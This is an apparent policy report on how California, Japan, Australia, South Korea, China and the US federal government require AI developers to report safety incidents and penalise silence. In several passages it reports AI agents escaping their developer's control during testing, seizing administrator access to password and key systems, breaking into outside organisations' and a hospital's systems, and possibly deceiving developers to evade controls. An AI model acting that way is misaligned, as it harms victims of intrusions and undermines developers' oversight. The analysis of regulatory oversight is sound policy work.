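According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reported that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026). The two figures may measure different things, since an agent can misbehave without escaping control.

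The complaint's targets include the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and a German website. In another case, agents gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores its passwords and keys. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. The state says some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

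Some of these incidents might have been reportable under SB 53's deception clause, because agents that take over their developer's own systems may well have deceived it to get around its controls. OpenAI has not published the details needed to tell whether they did, or whether any deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A general investigation gave California a total that a year of compulsory reporting had not made public. Cal OES may have known more than it could say, but the complaint's demand for information about "the full universe of incidents" suggests that the Attorney General's office had not found a complete account in the state's files.

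The complaint also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Under a reporting law, no deadline would have started if staff missed the signs, because they had discovered nothing. But if they saw the signs and ignored them, a deadline based on reasonable belief, like New York's, might have begun weeks earlier.

These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the premise of the suit. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He said the company took misalignment seriously and had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

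The claims that OpenAI misled customers or withheld information from investigators depend on what OpenAI itself said and did, even though it is right that its competitors had similar incidents. A better argument in its favour is that the complaint draws partly on incidents the company disclosed voluntarily. Some lawyers at other developers may now advise their clients to publish less. The state can reply that it is suing over the incidents and the assurances, and that OpenAI had not disclosed most of the 80 cases. Both points support compulsory reporting, because a company that must report gains nothing from being less candid than its competitors.

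### Penalties and unknown reports

No fine under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models had become public by early December 2026. This is not yet much evidence of whether regulators are willing to impose one. The AI Office had held its powers for only four months, and its procedure for imposing fines is slow. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. California could have acted under SB 53, but it sued under older laws. That decision is the only real evidence so far, and it suggests that prosecutors found SB 53 less useful than a consumer protection statute that was not designed for AI.

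The known incidents also don't reliably show which developers have the most trouble. OpenAI appears most often in this account partly because Hugging Face caught its agents, outside researchers then searched for more of their traces, and a state investigated the company. Nobody has examined most of its competitors as closely. A developer with no public incidents may be careful, or may have monitored too little to find any.

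SB 53 may also be working better than the public can see. Developers may have reported incidents to Cal OES that never reached the press, and those reports would be the most valuable to the state. The first evidence should come from the office's annual summaries, which begin in 2027.

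## How are Japan, Australia, South Korea and China designing their rules?

Japan plans to fine AI companies that disobey an official order, and South Korea's AI law already works this way. In China, a company can owe a fine simply for failing to report a cybersecurity incident. Australia has not yet decided. The choice affects how much a government learns, because officials cannot order a company to explain an incident they don't know about.

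### Why Japan's 2025 law has no penalties

Japan's parliament passed the AI law on 28 May 2025, and it was fully in force by 1 September. The Cabinet Office explains on its page about the law, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*, that Japan was lagging in AI development and use while many people worried about the risks. The government wanted a law that would both encourage innovation and deal with those risks.

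Japan's light approach came from an expert panel that advised the government before it drafted the law. Jiji Press reported in *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024) that the panel warned excessive regulation could hold back innovation. It wanted legal restrictions only where the state could not expect companies to act voluntarily. The panel expected the government to need information after a serious incident, so it proposed a legal basis for asking Japanese and foreign companies to cooperate. The official summary of the panel's interim report, by AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, recommends that the state investigate, collect information, and offer guidance and advice. It leaves most specific uses of AI to existing industry laws.

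Article 16 of the law follows that advice. It lets the government gather information about AI, analyse cases in which improper development or use has harmed people's rights and interests, and then give companies guidance, advice and information. Under Article 7, businesses that use AI are to cooperate with government policy. According to One Asia Lawyers Group's newsletter *日本のAI法制* (2026), Article 7 is in substance the only one of the law's 28 articles addressed to companies. A developer that ignores an official inquiry therefore faces no penalty.

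Japan has filled in the details of its rules with guidelines, which can be mild. For example, a draft code on training data covers both domestic and foreign AI companies but is not binding. Adnkronos' *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data* (2026) describes the code's "comply or explain" approach, under which a company can either follow the code and notify the government, or decline and publicly explain why.

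A government working group noted in November 2026 that some companies had refused to help with inquiries under Article 16, which rely on voluntary cooperation. It did not name the companies or the inquiries. These refusals are the most concrete reason for changing the law. A more general reason is that Article 16 deals with harm that has already happened, so it is doubtful whether officials can use it to ask about a danger that has not yet caused harm.

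### What the working group proposed

The Cabinet Office set up the working group in October 2026. Its seven members include academics, lawyers, the head of the Japanese AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. Officials presented a first draft of the new rules on 11 November. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) describes the draft, based on the meeting papers.

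The draft sorts AI by performance and risks by type, which gives four combinations. It proposes binding rules for only one of them, the specified risks of high-performance AI. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover the other three. For example, the new rules would not cover biased hiring software, even if it ran on a very capable model, because bias is not one of the specified risks.

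For high-performance AI, the draft lists four instruments:

- a duty on companies to take safety measures against the specified risks;
- reports from companies to the state;
- a power to recommend improvements; and
- a power to issue orders, with penalties for disobedience.

On 18 November the working group circulated a fuller outline. It limits the specified risks to those that could seriously disrupt society, such as cyberattacks, terrorism using chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive materials, and unexpected behaviour by an AI system. 日本時事新聞 reports that the working group considered it inappropriate to regulate AI development or use as such, or to cover all AI risks in one law.

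The duties would apply to companies that provide AI services, not to their users. The working group also wants to exempt most companies that only build on another company's model. If a Japanese insurer used OpenAI's model in its customer service, OpenAI would have to take the safety measures, but the insurer probably would not. The working group may also exempt systems designed for a narrow purpose if their design keeps the risk low.

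Under Japan's outline, companies would have to report serious harm, and the state could also demand information from them. The power to demand information could matter more for near misses, because the reporting duty seems to cover only harm that has happened. The working group considers it essential that the government can collect information quickly when serious harm has happened or might happen. A developer whose agent escaped without hurting anyone might have to report the escape only if officials asked. California officials have no such power to ask, so Japan's plan would still give the government more power to get information than SB 53 does.

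### Which breach leads to which penalty

The Japanese government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill on 27 November that would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks and report serious incidents, according to a Jiji news agency report carried by Tuoi Tre News, *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026).

The safety duties are more specific than those in California. For example, companies would have to make their models refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and stop their systems from breaking into other companies' servers. These examples come from IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Kyodo news agency report. Faisal reports that providers of models that can carry out cyberattacks would also have to verify their users' identities.

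| What a company does | What could follow |
|---|---|
| Takes inadequate safety measures | An inspection of its premises and a recommendation to improve |
| Ignores the recommendation | Public naming and a binding order |
| Disobeys the order | A fine of up to ¥100 million |
| Files a false report | A penalty |
| Refuses a demand for information | A penalty |
| Fails to report an incident that officials do not know about | Uncertain |

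Individuals could go to prison for up to a year. Faisal gives the ¥100 million figure and the prison term, while the Jiji and Kyodo reports describe the penalties without giving amounts.

The last row of the table is uncertain because the working group described the penalties in two ways, and the bill will have to settle which applies. The group's list of provisions includes penalties for breaking "reporting duties or orders", which would cover a company that hid a serious incident. But its explanation refers to "indirect" penalties for companies that do not respond when the government asks for a report or recommends a measure. Under that description, a company could stay silent about an incident and avoid a penalty by answering truthfully when officials eventually ask.

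A company with poor safeguards, however, would not face an immediate fine. The AI Safety Institute, a government body, would assess the technology and judge whether the safeguards are adequate. Officials would then recommend improvements, and could punish the company only if it ignored the recommendations and disobeyed an order. The aim is to deal with companies that refuse to cooperate at all, IT之家 reported, citing an earlier Kyodo story.

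The government wants to submit the bill to parliament's 2027 ordinary session, which usually opens in mid-January. Until parliament passes it, the 2025 law applies and companies have no enforceable duty to report.

### The members' doubts

When the working group first met, on 28 October, some members worried that new rules would have a chilling effect. A company that cannot tell whether a law covers it may hold back a product to be safe. Others warned against using the AI law for every problem that involves AI, since privacy law and industry rules already cover many of them. The later outline partly answers these concerns by promising clear criteria, protection for trade secrets and no duplicate reports under different laws. But it has no performance threshold yet, so companies still cannot tell who will have to comply.

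The working group looked at the European and American computation thresholds. One member pointed out that developers will need less computation over time and proposed that Japan also classify models by a combination of measured ability and number of users in Japan. Companies can check the number of users themselves, but it is a weaker guide to danger, because a few criminals with a very capable model could do more damage than millions of ordinary users.

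Members also worried that if Japan could not enforce its rules against foreign developers, who make the most widely used models, only Japanese companies would bear the burden.

Some members were concerned about too little regulation, and raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct penalties where public safety is at stake. Others noted that industry laws regulate the use of AI but not its development or testing, and asked what to do about open-weight models whose developers are unknown. Regulating service providers, as the outline does, does not fully solve the problem of these open-weight models, because people can download and run them without using a service.

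The companies that spoke to the working group disagreed too. Anthropic's Japanese arm called voluntary efforts insufficient. It supported mandatory incident reports and a risk report every six months, and wanted other countries to accept the same documents. Google asked the government to avoid duties that apply before a model's release and to limit reports to incidents such as those that actually cause serious damage in Japan. That limit would keep the number of reports low but leave out most near misses, as SB 53 does. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer in the SoftBank group, wanted officials to request only what they need and to apply the rules equally to foreign services.

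### Australia has recommendations but no duty

Australia started from a position similar to Japan's. In 2024 its government proposed compulsory safeguards for high-risk AI, but in the National AI Plan of December 2025 it chose to rely mainly on existing laws and promised an AI Safety Institute to study the risks.

The Medicare breach made that approach harder to defend. A rapid review in 2026 recommended compulsory safety reporting within a time limit and raised the possibility of a "failure to prevent" offence. Parliament has enacted neither, and the offence is further from becoming law because the government is only considering it. The government also plans a regulator, which would presumably receive the reports.

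Such a duty would require the developer to report what its own agents had done, whereas Australia's existing rules generally leave reporting to the victim. As in the Medicare case, a time limit would not help if the developer had not noticed the intrusion.

Australia has had a "failure to prevent" offence for foreign bribery since September 2024, which shows how an AI version might work. A company is guilty if an employee or agent bribes a foreign official for the company's benefit, unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors do not have to show that the directors knew about the bribe. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer whose AI agent broke into a hospital's computers would be guilty unless it could show that it had tested and monitored the agent properly.

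Such an offence would punish the intrusion rather than the failure to report it. Developers would have a strong reason to monitor their agents, since they would need the records to defend themselves. But the offence could discourage them from reporting, because each report might lead to a prosecution. The two recommendations could therefore conflict unless the law gave developers credit for reporting promptly.

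### South Korea has a threshold but no channel for incidents

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its heaviest safety duties apply to systems that were trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the American state laws, and that also meet criteria on how advanced they are and how much they affect people.

Article 32 requires developers of these systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. They must also set up ways to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT. But the act does not require them to tell the ministry when an incident occurs.

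In South Korea, reports of AI incidents reach the government mainly through financial supervision. Banks and other financial companies have to notify their supervisors of serious computer failures and intrusions. If an AI agent disrupts a bank's payments, the supervisor will hear about it from the bank. If the same agent disrupts a factory, or deceives the staff testing it, there may be no report. The bank is also poorly placed to explain the cause, because it has no access to the developer's logs.

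A separate law on information networks requires online service providers to report intrusions into their own systems within 24 hours of discovering them. This helps when somebody attacks an AI developer, but less when a developer's agent attacks somebody else, because the victim still has to report the intrusion rather than the developer.

South Korea's AI Basic Act sets fines of up to 30 million won for three breaches: failing to tell users that they are dealing with certain kinds of AI, failing to appoint a local representative, and disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation. If a developer neglects its safety duties under Article 32, the ministry must first investigate and issue an order, and can fine the company only if it disobeys.

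The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, which runs until January 2027, to give companies time to adapt. It is therefore too early to judge whether the fines work, but there is little reason to expect companies to disclose hidden incidents because of them, since the act does not make hiding one an offence.

### China requires fast reports about networks

Chinese rules reach AI developers in two ways. Companies must register many AI services, and they must report cybersecurity incidents.

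China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers of services open to the public that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The government therefore learns about a chatbot before most people can use it. Regulators can also ask any provider about its training data and how its algorithms work, and the provider must cooperate.

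But the assessments deal mainly with what a model will say. The national standard that companies use for them covers banned political content, discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of personal rights, among other subjects. Testers sample a model's answers, and at least 90% must be acceptable. This test does little to show whether a model would deceive its developer or help in a sophisticated cyberattack. The measures also exclude models that a company does not offer to the public in China, including those it uses only internally.

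The *Measures for the Administration of National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting* govern incident reporting and took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to network operators in China, a broad term that includes companies with online AI services. An ordinary operator must report a "relatively major" incident to the provincial authorities within four hours, while an operator of critical infrastructure has one hour to report. An incident is relatively major if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

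The first report can be incomplete, but it should describe the effects, the likely cause and the response so far. Within 30 days of dealing with the incident, the operator must send a full analysis, including who was responsible and what the operator has learned. The first report is due far sooner than under the American rules, and the American states don't require a follow-up report.

The definition of an incident is less suitable for AI. It covers harm to networks, data and the services that depend on them. Suppose an agent that a Chinese developer is testing breaks into a retailer's server and copies two million customer records. The retailer clearly has to report this, but it is less certain that the developer does, because its own network was not harmed. If the agent only deceives its testers, there is no network incident.

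China's Cybersecurity Law lets officials directly punish a company that fails to report. They can order it to correct the failure and fine it 10,000 to 50,000 yuan. If it refuses, or if the failure endangers network security, the fine rises to as much as 500,000 yuan, and officials may also fine the responsible managers. Since amendments took effect in January 2026, fines can reach 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious consequences. The reporting measures also provide for harsher punishment if late, false or missing reports lead to major harm. Officials can reduce or waive punishment for a company that had reasonable protections, reported on its own initiative and limited the damage.

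These rules may soon change. Faisal reports that in November 2026 China sped up work on a law covering the whole life cycle of AI systems.

### Fines for silence and fines for defiance

| Country | Can a company owe a fine for hiding an incident? | Can it owe a fine for defying an order? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan (planned) | Uncertain | Yes |
| Australia | Undecided | Undecided |
| South Korea | Not under the AI law | Yes |
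| China | Yes, if it is a network incident | Yes |

If a law punishes only defiance, even a huge fine will not deter silence. In the earlier calculation, hiding an incident costs p × (L + F) on average, where p is the chance of discovery, L the cost of reporting and F the fine for silence. Under an order-only rule, a company that officials discover can simply answer their questions and avoid the fine:

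expected cost of silence = p × L

If reporting a risk costs a developer L and the chance of discovery is p, silence costs pL on average, which is always less than L because p is below 1. For example, if a report costs $50 million and the chance of discovery is 20%, silence costs $10 million on average. This average is the same whether the fine for disobedience is ¥100 million or ¥100 billion, though public naming and lawsuits could still make silence expensive.

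An advantage of fining companies for defying orders is that officials know whether a company has obeyed. The company therefore compares the fine with the cost of obeying. If the Japanese government ordered a developer to withdraw a feature that earns $10 million in profit a week, a fine of ¥100 million (about $628,000) would equal less than 11 hours of that profit. A company that cared only about money would keep the feature unless the government could impose the fine repeatedly. The threat of prison is more serious, because an executive cannot treat it as a business expense.

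Regulators still have good reason to issue an order before a fine when the duty is vague. Companies and officials may honestly disagree about what counts as an adequate safeguard against cyberattacks, and an order specifies exactly what the company must do. A duty to report a serious incident can be much clearer, and a warning after months of silence comes too late to help the victims. Japan could use orders for safety measures and fine companies directly for concealing an incident. This would fit the working group's list of provisions and avoid punishing the honest mistakes that companies worry about.

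### How can these countries reach foreign developers?

Japan's working group concluded that foreign services should "naturally" fall under the law if people in Japan use them to a certain extent. The law could cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

Enforcing Japan's rules against foreign developers is harder. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have Japanese offices where officials can carry out inspections and deliver orders, but the models, logs and engineers may be in California, so a search in Tokyo may not find them. A developer with no office in Japan could ignore an order and a fine. Public naming would still work against a company that wants Japanese business customers, and may be the strongest sanction available against one with no assets in the country.

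South Korea requires large foreign providers without a Korean office to appoint a local representative. The duty applies, for example, to providers that average at least a million daily users in the country. The representative must submit the safety documents and serve as a contact for officials. The fine for not appointing one is no higher than the other fines under the act.

China takes a more forceful approach, in which the authorities can have access to a foreign generative AI service blocked if it breaks Chinese rules. Foreign developers must therefore comply to reach Chinese users, but blocking a service also ends whatever contact the government had with its developer. Japan and Australia would lose more by doing the same, because their companies and public services depend heavily on American models. They can instead make cooperation a condition of government contracts, which would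 give foreign developers a reason to answer questions even where a court could not easily collect a fine.

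## Why does the United States have no national reporting duty?

The United States briefly had a national reporting duty. In October 2023 President Joe Biden used a Korean War law about defence supplies to order AI developers to tell the federal government about large training runs and safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress has not passed a replacement, and its members disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws. For now, federal officials rely on voluntary arrangements.

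### Biden's order and the Commerce Department's rule

The order's text, in the Federal Register (2023), told the Secretary of Commerce to collect three kinds of information from companies that were developing the most capable models or intended to:

- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected them;
- who owned and held the models' weights, and how they guarded them; and
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, along with any safeguards the company had added.

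The most important tests covered biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself. Until the department set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

Anyone with a computing cluster theoretically capable of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and total computing power. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days, though real clusters run more slowly. Officials would therefore have known who could train a frontier model as well as who was already doing so.

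The department sent companies a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), which would have required companies to file a confidential report every quarter on the past three months and their plans for the next six. A company that fell below the threshold would have had to keep filing for seven more quarters, confirming each time that nothing had changed. The rule set no separate deadline for incidents, so the department might have learned of an escaped model months later. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order.

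### Was the order legal?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 helps the president ensure that American industry can supply the country's defence needs. Lawfare explains that Biden used Title VII, which covers information gathering, and not Title I, which lets the government compel companies to act. Title VII allows the president to demand reports and inspect records, including for studies of whether industry can support national defence. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

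Critics doubted that safety tests had much to do with defence supplies. At a U.S. House hearing, a member from South Carolina called the order "executive overreach" and "quite frankly, illegal", and cited a letter from the attorneys general of 20 states. Chilson (2024) told Congress that Biden could regulate the government's own use of AI but had misused the act to put new obligations on private companies. Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, considered it inconsistent to invoke emergency powers for AI but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production (Axios, 2023).

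The Commerce Department answered that manufacturers were already building AI into aircraft, missile launchers and satellites. To judge whether those products would work, it said, officials needed to know which models existed, how reliable they were and how well their developers protected them. It added that the country had to prepare for enemies who might use the models to develop weapons.

The first part of this answer is fairly convincing, because an unreliable model could make a weapon unreliable. The second part relies on a broader reading of the act. A test of whether a chatbot can help a terrorist make a pathogen reveals little about what American factories can supply, although the act's definition of national defence does include homeland security. Quarterly reports with no end date also look more like permanent regulation than an industry study. No court ruled on whether the act authorised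 the reporting requirement before the order was revoked.

Even if the courts had upheld the duty, it could easily have ended. A president can revoke a predecessor's order in a day, and the act expires unless Congress renews it. The extension Lawfare describes ran only through September 2026.

### A voluntary review before release

The Trump administration at first removed AI rules but changed course after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities. According to CSIS, the White House then briefly considered mandatory review of the most capable models. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that Trump rejected a draft order on 21 May and signed a much narrower one on 2 June.

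The June order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to decide which scores make a model a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary system for giving the government early access to such models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that the order does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval.

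Accounts differ on when the government gets access to a model. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) says up to 30 days before other partners, while 高, writing for Yicai in August, says up to 30 days before public release. The details are hard to check because the White House did not publish the framework, although it finished it by the deadline. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

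The review reportedly covers only closed models. Advisers told companies on 4 August that the government would not test open-weight models for the time being. That is an odd gap for a security programme, since a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

Separately, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But testing a model before release is different from receiving incident reports. The published terms of the June order do not require a company to tell the federal government if an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers during an internal test.

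### The "morally binding" commitment

After the summer's break-ins, the White House turned to the companies again. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of the largest AI companies signed voluntary standards called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reported. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

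Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan. Companies promise to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking, undergo independent audits, and have a board committee review progress reports on these controls. The administration announced no means of enforcement, and Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

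| Arrangement | What companies share | With whom | If they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 to 2025 | Training plans, security measures and test results | The Commerce Department | A fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, if the refusal is wilful |
| Review before release, 2026 | Early access to closed models with advanced hacking abilities | Federal agencies and trusted partners | No formal penalty |
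| Joint Commitment, 2026 | Progress reports on internal controls | A committee of the company's own board | No penalty |

The Joint Commitment would therefore help directors more than officials. Its terms are also vague. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said companies would "have to make (the commitments) more specific". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who circulated the first draft, called it a start.

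### Can a company really refuse?

A company is formally free to refuse to take part in the June review, but the government has other ways to put pressure on it. CSIS reports that on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, officials issued an export control directive that barred non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to 高, this forced Anthropic to take both models offline. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, whom officials approved one by one.

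Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the result a "soft compliance system". Ji thinks a company cannot really refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. Ropes & Gray (2026) likewise think the order, though voluntary in form, creates a lasting system for review. McDermott's lawyers add that courts could come to use voluntary practices as the standard for judging whether a developer was careful.

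Such pressure can give the government more influence over a release than any of the state laws do. But officials can use it only when they already know that a model is dangerous, and its use depends on the administration's priorities at the time. Companies also have no published rule to check for what is required of them. Five Democratic senators raised that complaint before the August meeting, asking the White House to explain its criteria and to work with Congress on a public framework.

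The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has more formal powers. Merken and Scarcella explain that it can act against a company that deceives customers about safety. It can also order companies to answer questions for a study, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. By early October, the FTC was reportedly preparing to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

### What the federal bills would require

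Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026. The bill would require developers to tell the Secretary of Commerce about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days of discovering them, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Commerce Department would pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours. It would also decide which models the law covers and set the reporting thresholds, after consulting developers and other experts.

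The bill's trigger for reporting is wider than California's, because a dangerous capability can be reportable before anyone gets hurt. If the bill had been law when OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach, and the breach had met the department's thresholds, a US agency would have received a report within a week, but the bill's main provisions would not have ensured that Australia received one.

How much the law covers would depend largely on those thresholds. If the department defined a dangerous capability narrowly to spare the industry paperwork, the law could cover little more than SB 53 does. PYMNTS mentions no penalty for failing to file a report.

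An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a much larger penalty. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and require developers of the largest models to hand over information on request, which could include weights and code. A developer that refused could not deploy its model, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. At that minimum rate, a fine would take 200 days to reach $200 million, the amount needed to deter silence in the earlier example.

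Merken and Scarcella reported that senators were also considering a proposal in September 2026 for a "duty of care", an obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. Under the proposal, the Secretary of Commerce could ask AI companies for evidence that they were taking such steps. The answers could reveal weak monitoring before an incident, which a duty to report incidents cannot do.

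The broadest proposal is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. CSIS finds that the draft's chapter on frontier models follows the same basic structure as the state laws and adds independent verification organisations. The draft would also preempt state laws on AI development for three years.

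None of these proposals has become law. Trump opposes federal legislation, according to Duball. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technological change had made an earlier congressional task force's recommendations obsolete.

### The fight over state laws

People who agree that developers should report disagree about whether federal law should preempt state laws. A single federal law would give companies one set of rules and could send every report to an agency with access to classified intelligence. But if Congress replaced the state laws with a weak duty, governments would learn less than they do now.

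Congress can preempt state laws, and so can a federal agency acting within the authority Congress has given it, but the president cannot cancel them by executive order. In 2025 the House passed a bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The administration has tried other ways to limit state AI laws. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended considering a state's AI rules when deciding on federal funding. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made some federal money conditional on states not having "onerous" ones. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The commission would probably struggle to defend such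 a standard in court, because Congress created it to regulate communications such as broadcasting and telephone services.

The Justice Department has since intervened in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado (Pillsbury, 2026). That case concerns a law on algorithmic discrimination, so even a federal victory might not affect duties to report catastrophic risks.

The developers disagree as well. According to 高, OpenAI wants Congress to replace the state laws with a national standard. Lehane's strategy is to get California, New York and Illinois to pass similar laws, then have Congress adopt the result nationwide. Anthropic opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as the state laws, and supports compulsory testing.

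SB 53 has a way to avoid duplicate reports without preemption. Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, even if it does not require reports to California. If a developer declares that it will follow the designated federal standard, the state treats it as meeting California's incident-reporting rules for as long as it does so. A developer that breaks the federal standard also violates SB 53, and California can seek a fine.

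Because a guidance document can qualify, California could in effect enforce a voluntary federal standard against companies that chose it. The White House's review framework would be a poor candidate because it deals with testing before release, and because it is secret, so Cal OES cannot compare it with state law. Moran's bill might qualify if the Commerce Department set thresholds at least as broad as California's. The clause covers only incident reports, so developers would still have to publish their own frameworks under state law.

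### Agreement on documents, disagreement on incidents

In August 2026, CSIS compared nine sets of rules and voluntary commitments: six US state bills, the EU code, the commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal from Anthropic. Four measures for developers appeared in all nine: writing a safety framework, publishing at least a redacted version of it, assessing their models' risks, and reducing those risks.

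CSIS attributes much of this agreement to the same companies, researchers and campaigners taking part in several of the negotiations. The state laws also took their threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's order. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the measures work than nine independent decisions would be, but it suggests that Congress could adopt them without surprising the companies.

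Rules on incident reporting vary more than rules on safety frameworks. Michigan's pending bill would let developers decide whether and how to report, while the laws already in force set deadlines that range from hours to weeks. The EU also treats more kinds of harm as reportable than any of the states do. Congress could copy the provisions on safety frameworks fairly easily, but it would have to choose among very different models for incident reports.

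### Does compelled disclosure violate free speech?

The First Amendment protects the right not to speak, for companies as well as people. Courts make an exception for ordinary commercial disclosures. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertisements if the requirement was reasonable and not too burdensome. The Court applied the exception narrowly in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), blocking a California law that required pregnancy centres opposed to abortion to post notices about state-funded services, including abortion.

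Two decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California pose a more direct threat to SB 53. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court blocked parts of a law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation, reasoning that the law forced them to reveal opinions on politically charged questions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the court objected to a law that required online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content. The companies would have given those assessments only to the state, so a reporting duty may not survive even if the reports are confidential.

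A developer could argue that SB 53 similarly forces it to give its opinion on a disputed subject, how dangerous its models are and how much risk is acceptable. California could reply that both cases concerned companies' judgements about other people's speech. The theft of a model's weights is a fact about security, and few people would defend using AI to build a biological weapon as a political opinion.

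A decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., also favours the state. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the court allowed regulators to require confidential reports from an investment manager, comparing the reports with the many other disclosures a government needs to function. The decision doesn't bind courts in California, but its reasoning fits a report that an agency needs for its work.

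On this reasoning, the duty to report incidents is the easiest to defend, because the reports are short and mostly factual. The duty to publish a framework is harder to defend, especially where a company must explain what it considers a catastrophic threshold. California may have reduced the risk of a successful challenge by letting each developer choose its own thresholds and wording. A law that required more informative frameworks, for instance ones that state a maximum risk, would be easier to challenge.

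### Can one state regulate a national industry?

The second constitutional objection is that state AI laws burden interstate trade. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats local and out-of-state businesses alike is invalid if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

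Opponents of state laws argue that a developer normally trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state in effect sets the rules for everyone. The December 2025 order told the Justice Department's task force to use this argument against those laws.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court made it harder to win a challenge to a state law based on its effects in other states. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork its residents ate came from other states. Farmers complained that California was controlling how they raised animals elsewhere. The court upheld the law and rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it changes what companies do outside the state.

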